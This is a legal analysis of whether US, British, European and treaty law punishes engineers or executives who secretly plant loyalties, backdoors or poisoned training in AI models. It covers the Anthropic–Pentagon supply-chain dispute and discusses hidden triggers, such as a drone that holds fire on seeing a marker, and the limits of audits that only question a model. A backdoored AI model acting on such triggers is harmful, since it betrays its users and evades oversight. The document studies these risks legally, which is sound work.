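The False Claims Act applies after a sale has gone wrong. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the defense secretary can exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as weapons and intelligence networks, before anything goes wrong. The law, which Congress first enacted in 2010, covers "supply chain risk," the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function," or otherwise subvert it to spy on it or degrade it.

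Those words fit a secret loyalty better than the CFAA's definition of damage does. The secretary can act on a risk without proving that a hidden behavior exists. But the law requires the secretary to consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress. The penalty is lost business, so it wouldn't punish the engineer who did the tampering.

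It is unclear who counts as an "adversary." The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described threats from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements." The law clearly applies if a hostile state paid the engineer. An engineer acting to raise the value of their own shares is disloyal to their employer but isn't obviously an adversary of the United States.

### The dispute with Anthropic

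The first major test of these powers against an AI developer involved restrictions the company had openly announced. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. U.S. defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

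On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or force it to supply the model under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He also said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on March 3, one under § 3252 and the other under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. When the dispute began, Lawfare could find only one publicly reported use of either power.

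A four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the government's reasons. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during military operations, and that the Pentagon would be operating a black box controlled by a hostile party, "which could contain hidden biases or backdoors."

Anthropic replied that it had no way to interfere with the model during an operation. It hands the model over to the Pentagon or a contractor. After that, it can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. An update means replacing the whole model, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new one before use. The government produced no evidence to the contrary and switched to arguing that a future version might arrive already poisoned.

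The second argument is more technically plausible, because a backdoor trained in before delivery needs no later access and could escape tests that only question the model. But Judge Rita Lin pointed out that many defense suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The remaining difference was that the Pentagon didn't trust Anthropic, mainly because of what the company had said in public.

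Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She held that § 3252 is aimed at "covert acts or hacks," not at a supplier's public position on contract terms, and found no articulable reason to suspect that Anthropic would commit sabotage. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Nothing in the record showed that it had considered less intrusive measures. The regulations assigned the risk assessment to the intelligence under secretary, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. On March 4 Michael had emailed the company that "we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Her order leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

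The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case and asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On September 25 it upheld the designation two to one. The majority distinguished Lin's ruling because the 2018 Act refers to "any person," not an "adversary," according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

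Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorized. Anthropic had acknowledged training restrictions into the model. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions but said the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The America First Policy Institute had similarly argued in support of the government that a supplier's power to alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

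Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the Act doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading would keep the law focused on concealment. Under the majority's reading, the government could act against all four versions of the supplier preference without asking about motive, but it could also act against a company that had disclosed everything.

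Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading of the law "presumptively reaches every government contractor," according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on November 18, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, given its record of reversing panels that had sided with the executive. Meanwhile, Lin's injunction blocks the § 3252 designation, but the Pentagon may use the 2018 Act to keep Claude out of its own contracts.

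### If the loyalty is to the government's own officials

The False Claims Act and the exclusion laws are designed for cases where the government is the victim, so they work badly if a senior official wants the hidden behavior. Under *Escobar*, if an agency knows about a violation and keeps paying, that undermines any claim that the violation was material. The Justice Department can also have a whistleblower's case dismissed over the whistleblower's objection, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Polansky* (2023).

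The Foundation for American Innovation, which filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, argues that nobody in the executive branch has a reason to look for this kind of loyalty. Agencies will test whether a model favors its developer or a foreign power, because they would suffer if it did, but they have no such motive to test whether it favors them. Every official body currently positioned to test frontier models belongs to the executive branch.

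The executive can also influence AI companies without giving an order. It buys AI models, grants export licenses for chips, enforces antitrust law and decides which products are secure enough for agencies to use. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. A company that depends on these decisions may guess what officials would like and train its model accordingly. The foundation cites the Biden administration's efforts to get social media platforms to remove posts as an example of pressure on private firms. Two lower courts thought those efforts were probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue.

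The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the president's control, either in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, or in a new body. The evaluator would test both the models that agencies use and the commercial versions, and check that they put the law above any executive official. It would report to Congress and publish what it could. Until then, independent researchers could test the commercial models that congressional staff already use. The foundation thinks AI companies might welcome this, because they could tell an official who wanted a backdoor that the evaluators would find it.

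That reassurance depends on tests that don't yet work reliably. The foundation itself describes an experiment in which auditors found a planted goal when they had the model's weights and training data, but failed when they could only question the model. An evaluator would therefore need the companies' most valuable secrets, and each extra copy of the weights could be stolen. The foundation also concedes that an evaluator could use its access to shape a model as well as check it. Moving the evaluator to Congress would give different politicians that opportunity.

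Judging whether a model is "loyal to the law" is also harder than checking whether it favors a supplier, because officials disagree about what the law requires. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should set limits on uses that the Pentagon considered lawful. An evaluator could avoid some of these disputes by looking only for undisclosed differences in how a model treats particular people, parties or offices, and leaving Congress to judge those differences.

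The Constitution also limits what the GAO could do with its findings. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the GAO's head decide binding budget cuts, because Congress may not control how laws are carried out and it can remove that official. The GAO could probably test models and report hidden loyalties, but it couldn't order an agency to stop using a model. Congress would have to pass a law or cut off the money, and a president who benefited from the loyalty could veto either one.

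## Do sabotage and espionage laws protect models used for defense?

An agency that has bought a rigged model can recover money or stop buying, but neither remedy imprisons the person who rigged it. The sabotage chapter of the federal criminal code, 18 U.S.C. §§ 2151 to 2156, allows prison sentences for people who damage military supplies or deliberately make them badly. Unlike the CFAA's damage offense, its main offenses don't depend on whether the defendant had permission, so an order from the chief executive or a board vote wouldn't by itself make the conduct lawful. The prosecutor instead has to prove that the thing was military and that the defendant intended to interfere with the national defense, both of which are difficult when the thing is an AI model.

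### Wartime and peacetime offenses

Congress passed the first version of the federal sabotage law in 1918, for use only while the country was at war, and added a peacetime offense in 1940. The law now has separate offenses for damage and for defective production, in both wartime and peacetime.

| Section | When it applies | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| § 2153 | War or declared national emergency | Damaging war material, premises or utilities | Intent to obstruct defense, or reason to believe the act may do so | 30 years |
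| § 2154 | War or declared national emergency | Making them defectively | The same | 30 years |
| § 2155 | Any time | Damaging national-defense material, premises or utilities | Intent to obstruct the national defense | 20 years, or life if someone dies |
| § 2156 | Any time | Making them defectively | Intent to obstruct the national defense | 10 years |

Another offense, § 2152, concerns harbor defenses and submarine mines. Congress raised the maximum prison term under § 2155 from ten years to 20 in 2001, according to the U.S. Code's amendment notes.

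The wartime offenses are also easier to prove. In *United States v. Johnson*, a 1987 case about an airman who threw a bolt into a jet engine, the Court of Military Appeals explained that "reason to believe" is an objective test. The prosecutor only has to show that a reasonable person would have expected the act to interfere with defense, so an engineer who never thought about the military could be guilty. The 1940 bill originally included similar words in the peacetime offense, but Congress deleted them after a floor debate.

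Prosecutors can't rely on just any emergency to use the wartime offenses. In January 1969, Cameron Bishop dynamited power-line towers around Denver, hoping to cause enough turmoil to bring American troops home from Vietnam. Prosecutors charged him under § 2153, relying on an emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950 over Korea rather than on a state of war. In *United States v. Bishop* (1977), the Tenth Circuit threw out the convictions because an 18-year-old proclamation hadn't given Bishop fair notice that the wartime law applied. The court added that prosecutors could have used § 2155.

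Presidents now keep dozens of emergencies in force, many to support sanctions. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year, so these are more current than Truman's was. But an engineer could still object that she had no warning from an emergency about a foreign government's assets that retraining a chatbot had become wartime sabotage.

### Are model weights "national-defense material"?

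The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section, § 2151, defines national-defense material to include arms, ammunition, livestock, fuel, clothing and "all other articles of whatever description" that are "intended for, adapted to, or suitable for" use in the national defense, along with their parts and ingredients. War material has a very similar definition. Premises are the places where people make, repair or store such material, the machinery inside them, and all military installations. Utilities are mostly transport, power, water and communications.

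A prosecutor would stress that the definition covers articles "of whatever description." It also doesn't require the government to own the article, or even to have bought it. A model that steers a drone is part of the drone in much the same way as its guidance computer, and someone who rewrote a missile's software to make it miss would plainly have injured the missile.

The defense would answer that everything on the list is a physical object. Congress last changed these definitions in 1954, before anyone sold software as a separate product. In *McBoyle*, the Supreme Court refused to stretch a list of vehicles to cover an airplane, and model weights have less in common with listed items such as livestock than an airplane has with a truck. The Federal Circuit also held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that "articles" in a tariff law meant material things, not digital files sent over the internet.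 That ruling interpreted a different statute, so it is only persuasive authority here.

The prosecution seems to have the better argument when a model is installed in a weapon, but its argument is much less certain for weights alone. The laws are hardest to apply to a hosted model, because the agency sends questions to the developer's servers and receives only text. The prosecutor could call the data center national-defense premises, but unless it belongs to the military, that argument depends on the weights being national-defense material. Calling the servers a utility is no easier. The list of utilities includes "machine," but the Court of Military Appeals read "aircraft" in the same list as covering only aircraft that can carry troops or defense material, which servers do not carry.

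Section 2155 also requires that the defendant "injures, destroys, contaminates or infects" the material. According to the U.S. Code's notes on § 2153, Congress added the idea of contamination in 1954 with bacteriological warfare in mind, so "contaminates" may be a poor fit for poisoned training data. "Injures" is more likely to cover a backdoor. In *United States v. Peacock*, a military case about an airman who put foreign objects in an aircraft's fuel tanks, the court interpreted "damage" in military law as any change that impairs the property's operational readiness. A hidden trigger that makes a drone hold its fire would meet that test, while a preference for one supplier might not.

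The defective-production offense, § 2156, avoids part of this problem because it covers anyone who, with the required intent, willfully makes national-defense material "in a defective manner." An engineer who builds in a behavior from the first training run can argue under the CFAA that there was never a sound model to damage, but that argument doesn't help under § 2156.

Concealment is not part of the definition of either offense. A company that openly sells a model trained to refuse certain military tasks has delivered what it said it would, so it would be strange to call the model "defective." But the wording doesn't settle whether it is, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over supply-chain exclusion shows that officials may treat an announced restriction as a threat.

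### What a saboteur has to intend

The two leading civilian cases on intent involved religious protesters and had different outcomes. In November 1984, Carl and Paul Kabat, brothers and Catholic priests, and two companions took a jackhammer to a Minuteman II missile silo in Missouri. They did about $29,000 of damage before military security found them holding hands and singing. A jury convicted them of sabotage. In *United States v. Kabat* (1986), the Eighth Circuit upheld their convictions two to one, along with that of a man who had attacked a second silo in sympathy.

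The protesters said they didn't intend to harm the national defense, because they believed that disarming the missiles would make the country safer. The court held that "national defense" means what people commonly recognize as the country's military preparations, whether or not the defendant thinks they are wise. Someone who means to interfere with those preparations has the necessary intent, even if the motive is to save lives. Judge Bright, dissenting, argued that the attack was symbolic. The silo's lid weighed more than 100 tons and could withstand a nuclear explosion a quarter of a mile away, and the protesters knew they couldn't harm the missile.

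*USA v. Megan Rice* (2015), a Sixth Circuit case that lawyers usually call *Walli* after another defendant, arose from a break-in at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In July 2012, Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two Army veterans cut through four layers of fences to reach a building that stored enriched uranium, where they spray-painted slogans, splashed blood and struck a corner with small hammers. They did about $8,000 of damage, and the complex shut down for 15 days while the government investigated its security. When the three refused to plead guilty to trespassing and damaging government property, prosecutors replaced the trespassing charge with sabotage.

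The Sixth Circuit reversed the protesters' sabotage convictions. Judge Kethledge wrote that the prosecution must prove that a defendant either consciously wanted to impair the country's capacity to wage war or defend itself, or knew that this was practically certain to happen. Cutting fences and delaying shipments isn't enough. He said that slashing an F-15's tires is sabotage at a forward base in Alaska but not in an Air Force museum. Y-12 made parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never showed that a short shutdown would have affected the arsenal. The protesters hoped for eventual disarmament, but their purpose in hanging the banners was to protest.

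Judge Boggs dissented, arguing that the statute doesn't require any particular amount of interference. In his example, someone who destroys a pallet of artillery shells at the factory is a saboteur, even without proof of where the shells were going.

### When the saboteur works there

An AI insider is more like the military employees in these cases than like the protesters. The Eighth Circuit distinguished the Kabats from a frustrated employee whose employer "just happened to be the military." Airman John Johnson was that kind of employee. He had just received a letter of reprimand when he threw the bolt, and he said he was angry and did not intend to harm the national defense. The Court of Military Appeals held that if he knew harm to the national defense was practically certain, his motive didn't matter. He had attended a briefing on aircraft sabotage less than two weeks earlier, which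 suggested he knew. But the court set aside the sabotage findings because the trial judge had not properly explained the law to the panel.

In *United States v. Vega* (1994), the Court of Military Appeals upheld a sergeant's guilty plea to sabotage although he said he hadn't been trying to harm the country. Ronald Vega, sent to repair a cracked wing on a refueling plane, heard that the crew would only patch it with sealant. He thought that was unsafe, so he cut wires throughout the aircraft to stop it from flying. An engineer who secretly trains a targeting model to refuse strikes the engineer thinks are unlawful would be in a similar position. If the engineer knows the refusals will obstruct military operations, a good reason for causing them is no defense.

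### A commercial model that the military buys

Suppose the lone engineer plants the supplier preference in a general-purpose model, and the Air Force subscribes a year later. The engineer wanted the favored firm's shares to rise and wasn't thinking about the military. Section 2155 requires the person to have the intent when they do the damage, so learning about the Air Force contract afterward and saying nothing probably wouldn't violate it.

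The result would probably be the same even if the engineer knew from the start that the military used the model. An Air Force office that pays too much for furniture loses money, but the country can still fight. Kethledge gave pens stolen from the Pentagon as an example of a loss that doesn't amount to sabotage. The board's secret policy would fall outside sabotage law for the same reason, even though the directors' approval is no defense.

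A different hidden behavior could change the answer. If the engineer trained the same commercial model to understate the range of a hostile country's missiles, hoping to mislead American planners, the conscious wish to impair American defenses would be clear. The remaining dispute would be whether a general-purpose model is national-defense material. The phrase "suitable for" is broad enough to include one, along with most other products.

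### A version built for defense

The case is much stronger if the engineer works on a model built for a weapon. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a drone that fails to engage when it sees a certain marker. An engineer who planted that behavior for an enemy would intend the failure. The engineer could be convicted even if nobody had yet shown the drone a marker, because the Sixth Circuit didn't require the harm to be immediate and § 2155 covers attempts. The court also relied on *Ortiz*, in which a military court upheld the sabotage conviction of an airman who had disabled a safety system on an F-15 in Alaska. The plane was unarmed and was out of service for only about an hour.

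Even in a defense model, the supplier preference is a borderline case. Suppose the model orders spare parts for fighter jets, and the favored firm charges 3% more than its rivals. The engineer has cheated the Air Force, and fraud law is the natural response. If the engineer also knows that the firm delivers three weeks late and that jets will be grounded waiting for parts, a jury could find that the engineer was practically certain of the harm. Under Boggs's reading, a few grounded jets would be enough harm.

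### Damage to government property

Prosecutors have an easier charge if the government owns what the engineer damaged. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1361, willfully damaging government property, or property being made for the government, carries up to ten years in prison if the damage exceeds $1,000. Prosecutors don't have to prove intent to obstruct the national defense. The Y-12 protesters' convictions under this section stood.

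A recent case shows how a property charge can be useful. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan accuse Daithi O'Corrain of breaking into a U.S. military transport plane at Shannon Airport in Ireland and wrecking it, according to CBS News' *Ax-wielding man destroys $60M U.S. military plane in Ireland, prosecutors say*. The FBI said the attack jeopardized critical military operations. Prosecutors charged him with destruction of government property, which carries up to 10 years in prison, rather than peacetime sabotage, which carries up to 20.

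Ownership is the obstacle to applying these laws to AI models. Developers usually license a model and keep the weights, so an agency that subscribes may not own anything that an engineer altered. A model that a contractor trains specifically for the Pentagon fits these laws better, particularly if the contract gives the government title to it.

### Foreign agents and spies

If a foreign intelligence service, rather than the favored firm, pays the engineer, prosecutors could charge several more offenses, some of which don't depend on whether the model was military.

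18 U.S.C. § 951 makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to act in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. Lawful commercial transactions are exempt, but secretly rigging an employer's model for a bribe is very unlikely to qualify for that exemption. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the model was damaged or that anyone lost money. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of this offense and others after he took a luxury watch and money from a Saudi official in return for help that included information about users.

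The federal economic espionage law, 18 U.S.C. § 1831, is best known for banning the theft of trade secrets for a foreign government, but it also covers someone who "alters" a trade secret without authorization while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. The maximum sentence is 15 years. A company's unreleased weights are probably a trade secret, so Banerjee and Aarne have good reason to think the law applies when a foreign state is behind the tampering. Their word "clearly" may be too strong, because the usual case involves taking a secret. In January 2026, for example, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He had copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers, and prosecutors said he intended to benefit China.

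The espionage offenses in 18 U.S.C. §§ 793 and 794 protect information about the national defense. Planting a backdoor in a drone doesn't reveal any information, but telling a foreign government which marker triggers it probably does, and could be punished under § 794 by life in prison or, in some circumstances, death.

These laws are much harder to apply to an executive who wants personal influence, because no foreign government directs the work or benefits from it, and the executive can keep every secret inside the company. Section 1832, a domestic trade-secret offense, also covers unauthorized altering, but the defendant must intend to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. An executive who wants political power could deny that intent and argue that the company had authorized the change.

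Sabotage law may still apply if the model serves the military. An executive who secretly trained a command system to obey him over its commanders would intend to interfere with the national defense, and under *Kabat* it wouldn't matter if he thought he would run the defense better. The case would be weaker if he slanted the system's briefings toward his own views, because after *Walli* the prosecutor would need to connect the slant to the country's ability to fight. If the president or defense secretary had asked for the hidden loyalty, the prosecutor would have to argue that the people in charge of the national defense were obstructing it.

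## How do British, European and treaty laws define the offense?

Britain and the United States both punish unauthorized access to computers, but Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* defines tampering more broadly, to include almost anything a person does to a computer without permission. Parliament passed the Act in response to a high-profile hacking incident involving the Duke of Edinburgh, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*.

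Section 1, the access offense, carries up to two years in prison. Section 3 carries up to ten and fits a rigged model much better. A person commits the section 3 offense by doing something to a computer, knowing the act is unauthorized, with intent to impair the operation of a computer or program, hinder access to data, or make data less reliable. Being reckless about those results is also enough.

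### Who can permit a change

Under section 17(8) of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, an act is unauthorized unless the person doing it has responsibility for the computer and is entitled to decide whether the act may be done, or has consent from someone who meets both conditions. The definition concerns the particular act, so a valid login doesn't by itself make an act authorized.

The lone engineer might claim to be responsible for the computer, since post-training is part of the job. But the engineer would also need the right to decide that the company's model should secretly favor a firm whose shares the engineer owns, and no employer gives staff that right. The Fifth Circuit reached a similar result in *Thomas*, but it had to interpret "without authorization" itself, whereas British judges have a statutory definition.

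English courts have limited the consent that people can infer from an open system. David Lennon was 16 when the insurer Domestic & General dismissed him. In January 2004 he set a program to send the company emails until someone stopped it. It sent about half a million, most of which appeared to come from the human resources manager. A youth court judge found no case to answer, because the company's servers existed to receive email. In the High Court appeal, *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006), Mr Justice Jack accepted that anyone with an email server normally consents to receiving messages. But he compared the company to a householder, who lets visitors walk up the path without consenting to burglars or to having the letter box choked with rubbish.

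Jack suggested testing whether Lennon knew he lacked permission by considering what answer he would have expected if he had asked the company first. An engineer who asked, "May I train the model to favor a firm I own shares in, and tell nobody?" would expect to be told no. Lord Justice Keene added that an open configuration doesn't imply consent to an attack. *Van Buren*, by contrast, made access depend largely on which parts of a computer system were open to the user. Lennon later pleaded guilty, and a court sentenced him to a curfew, according to Pinsent Masons' *Denial of service attacker sentenced to curfew*.

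*Lennon* is an imperfect precedent for insiders because the defendant had already lost his job. The court also applied older wording, which required an unauthorized "modification" of a computer's contents. Parliament has since replaced "modification" with the broader word "act" and kept nearly the same definition of consent.

Purpose matters less under the access offense. In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), two police officers obtained details of cars from the national police computer for private reasons, much as Sergeant Van Buren did, and the High Court held that they hadn't committed the offense. Two years later, in a case about an American Express employee, the House of Lords made clear that an employer's instructions still count. The employee could open any customer's account on the system but had permission to open only those assigned to her. An engineer who opens another team's models without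 permission may therefore commit the British access offense even if the software allows it.

### What counts as impairment

British prosecutors don't have to prove "damage" to a model that still works, which is difficult under American law. Under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the person must have intended impairment or been reckless about it, whether or not any impairment occurred, and temporary impairment counts. The section also has no equivalent of the $5,000 loss that usually makes the American offense a felony.

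"Reliability" also fits a hidden preference better than "integrity" does. In *Zezev and Yarimaka* (2002), which Jack quoted in *Lennon*, the High Court considered the extradition of two men accused of breaking into the computer system of the financial-data company Bloomberg. Mr Justice Wright said that putting a bogus email in a computer's files under someone else's name impairs the reliability of the data there. The computer may still run perfectly, but its contents mislead people about where they came from. A model that presents a planted preference as impartial advice misleads people in a similar way. The defense would reply that a false sender is a plain factual error, while recommending a decent supplier slightly too often is not.

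The offense is broader for insiders than its American counterpart because it covers recklessness, while the American offense requires them to intend the damage. For example, to meet a deadline, an engineer might skip a compulsory review of a change, knowing that the change might make the model's answers worse. Even without a hidden aim, the engineer could be guilty of an offense with a ten-year maximum sentence. Prosecutors would have to use their discretion to separate such carelessness from covert tampering.

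Section 3ZA, which Parliament added in 2015, covers unauthorized acts that cause serious damage, or create a significant risk of it, to human welfare, the environment, a country's economy or its national security. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison, or life if the act threatens lives or national security. Because a significant risk is enough, prosecutors wouldn't have to wait for someone to trigger a backdoor in a model that controls a power grid. The act also needn't be the main cause of the harm. The supplier preference would fall far short of serious damage. A loyalty designed to help a politician hold on to power is harder to fit under the section, because elections and courts aren't on the list and prosecutors would have to argue that the harm was to national security.

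Section 3A makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to make or supply an "article" intending someone to use it in one of these offenses. An article can be a program or data, so poisoned training examples could qualify, and so could a model whose hidden behavior attacks its users' computers.

Prosecutors can use section 3 if either the accused or the computer was in the relevant part of the United Kingdom. It covers an engineer in London who retrains a model on servers in Oregon, and an engineer in California who tampers with servers in London. It also covers British nationals working elsewhere, if the act is also a crime there.

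### When leaders give the order in Britain

Section 17(8) also applies to a person who causes someone else to do the act, so the chief executive who gives the secret order can't avoid liability just because someone else carries it out. As in the United States, the prosecution would have to argue that hiding the change from the board invalidated the chief executive's usual authority over the product. Jack's test would help, because it depends on what answer the chief executive would have expected from the directors. But no reported British case appears to have decided when a senior officer's permission is invalid.

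An engineer who obeys the chief executive has a better defense under the Act than under US law. The Act expressly requires knowledge that the conduct is unauthorized, so an honest belief that the chief executive could approve the change should be a sufficient defense, with no need to argue about how far the word "intentionally" extends.

If the board approves the preference, the company has consented to changing its own model, and section 3 doesn't apply to the company's computers. It could still apply to customers' computers. In *R v Whitaker* (1993), a software developer used a hidden lock to stop a client from using a program after a payment dispute. He argued that he still owned the rights in the software and could change it as he liked. Magistrates in Scunthorpe convicted him because the contract didn't give him that right, though the result might have been different if the client had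 agreed to the lock. Magistrates' decisions don't bind other courts, and a lock that stops a program from running is a much plainer impairment than a skewed answer. But the reasoning would apply to a developer whose customers download a model without knowing what its directors put in it. It wouldn't help customers who only receive text from the developer's servers.

### Abusing a position, and making the company pay

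Section 4 of the Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, fills part of the gap. It covers people whose position requires them to "safeguard, or not to act against, the financial interests of another person." They commit a crime if they dishonestly abuse that position, intending to make a gain, cause a loss or expose someone to a risk of loss. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The official notes to the Act give the example of a software company's employee who copies its products to sell privately.

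The lone engineer comes close to committing this offense. An employee is generally expected not to act against the employer's financial interests, and the engineer wants the favored firm to earn more. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove a bribe, which American honest-services fraud requires, or that anyone relied on a lie. The chief executive who gives the secret order is just as exposed to prosecution, because someone who abuses a position can still commit the offense even if they had the power to give permission.

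Gains and losses must still be in money or other property. An engineer who plants a political loyalty in a model does not directly intend either. A prosecutor could argue that the engineer knowingly exposed the employer to a risk of loss, since customers would leave if they found out. The main dispute at trial would probably be whether knowingly creating that risk amounts to intending it.

Directors who approve the preference and advertise impartial advice could be charged with fraud by false representation under section 2 of the same Act, and so could the company. To convict a company, British prosecutors traditionally had to show that someone who was its "directing mind and will" had committed the crime, which was difficult in large firms. Since December 2023, under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act, a company is also guilty of fraud and other listed economic crimes if a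 senior manager commits them while acting within actual or apparent authority. Since September 2025, a large organization can also be guilty of failing to prevent a fraud that an employee commits to benefit it, unless it had reasonable prevention procedures.

The Computer Misuse Act offenses aren't on the list of economic crimes, but the bill that became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* proposed extending the senior-manager rule to every offense. If the chief executive had only apparent authority to give the secret order, there was no real consent, so a crime took place. But under the extended rule, apparent authority would also be enough to make the company guilty. Oddly, the company could then be guilty of tampering with its own model. Prosecutors would have little reason to bring that charge unless the company had also profited.

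### Sabotage for a foreign power

Section 12 of Britain's National Security Act 2023 creates a sabotage offense that avoids many of the problems with the American one. It covers damage to any asset, military or not, including electronic systems and information. Damage includes alteration and loss of reliability. Recklessness about the damage is enough, and the maximum sentence is life.

The prosecutor must show that the conduct had a purpose which the defendant knew, or ought to have known, was prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. The conduct must also be linked to a foreign power, but intending to benefit one is enough, even without instructions from it. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that the conduct was unauthorized, so a board that agreed to plant a backdoor for a foreign intelligence service couldn't rely on its own consent. The offense doesn't cover an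 executive who wants a loyal model purely for personal power, or a domestic firm that pays for recommendations.

Parliament has since added to these powers. The *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026), which became law in July 2026 according to MI5 (2026), lets ministers designate bodies engaged in threat activity linked to a foreign power, much as they ban terrorist groups. Designation could make it easier to prosecute the people who work through a front company, but it doesn't change what counts as tampering.

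### The pending British reform

A separate law, the National Security Bill, is due to reform the Computer Misuse Act, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The government announced the plan in the King's Speech in May 2026. It wants new orders to control the behavior of cybercriminals and powers to search people suspected of hiding evidence for others. In its notes, the government also promises to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals," according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*.

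The campaign wants a legal defense for good-faith research, because security professionals can commit the access offense when they test systems without the owner's permission. Such a defense could also help people who look for hidden loyalties in other companies' models, if it covered them. In the parliamentary debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), the opposition's Ben Spencer proposed a review of whether the defense was needed. None of the announced changes concerns insiders or the definition of consent. In December 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* still described the bill as the means of carrying out future plans.

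### "Without right" in Europe and the treaties

The main international agreement is the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001. About 80 countries have joined, including the United States and Britain. Article 4 requires them to criminalize intentional "damaging, deletion, deterioration, alteration or suppression of computer data without right," but lets them limit the offense to cases of serious harm. Article 5 covers seriously hindering a computer system in these ways.

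Article 4 lists alteration alongside damage, so changing a model's weights would fit it even if the model still worked. But the change must be made "without right." The convention's explanatory report links this phrase to various kinds of authority, including contracts and consent, and leaves the details to national law. Permission to retrain a model for an employer doesn't give an engineer the right to retrain it for someone else, but a country could reasonably interpret "without right" more narrowly and still comply with the treaty.

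The European Union's Directive 2013/40/EU defines "without right" more specifically, as conduct "not authorised by the owner or by another right holder of the system" or part of it, or not permitted under national law. Member states must punish intentional, unauthorized alteration of data, at least in cases that aren't minor, with a maximum sentence of at least two years, or at least five if it causes serious damage. A recital, which explains the directive's aims, adds that breaking an employer's rules on private computer use shouldn't by itself be a crime. The U.S. Supreme Court raised a similar concern in *Van Buren*, but the recital concerns access and doesn't excuse altering data.

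The lone engineer and the paid engineer both lack the owner's authorization, but if the board approves the preference, the owner has authorized it. It might still be "without right" under the last part of the definition, which covers conduct that national law doesn't permit. As with the American damage offense, though, some other law would first have to forbid the hidden loyalty.

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime closely follows the wording of the Budapest Convention in its articles on interfering with data and systems. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and about 70 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. Britain and the European Union signed, but the United States did not. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and by early 2026 very few signatories had ratified it. Once in force, it would require countries to pass laws but wouldn't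 itself make the engineer a criminal.

### Altering data in Germany

Germany's Criminal Code defines the offense broadly. Under section 303a, anyone who unlawfully deletes, suppresses, makes unusable or alters data faces up to two years in prison or a fine. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the change made anything worse, so showing that a rigged model works as well as before is no defense. Section 303b, on computer sabotage, carries up to five years if the data processing is important to a business, and up to ten in especially serious cases. It requires a substantial disruption, which a model's hidden preference for one supplier probably wouldn't cause.

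Whether an engineer acts "unlawfully" depends partly on who has the right to decide about the data. In 2013 the higher regional court in Nuremberg held that this right generally belongs to the person who stored the data, even when an employee creates it for an employer. A lone engineer could try to use that ruling for a new version of a model produced by the engineer's own training run. The argument is weaker if the engineer altered weights that the company had already approved, and weaker still for a product that hundreds of people built together.

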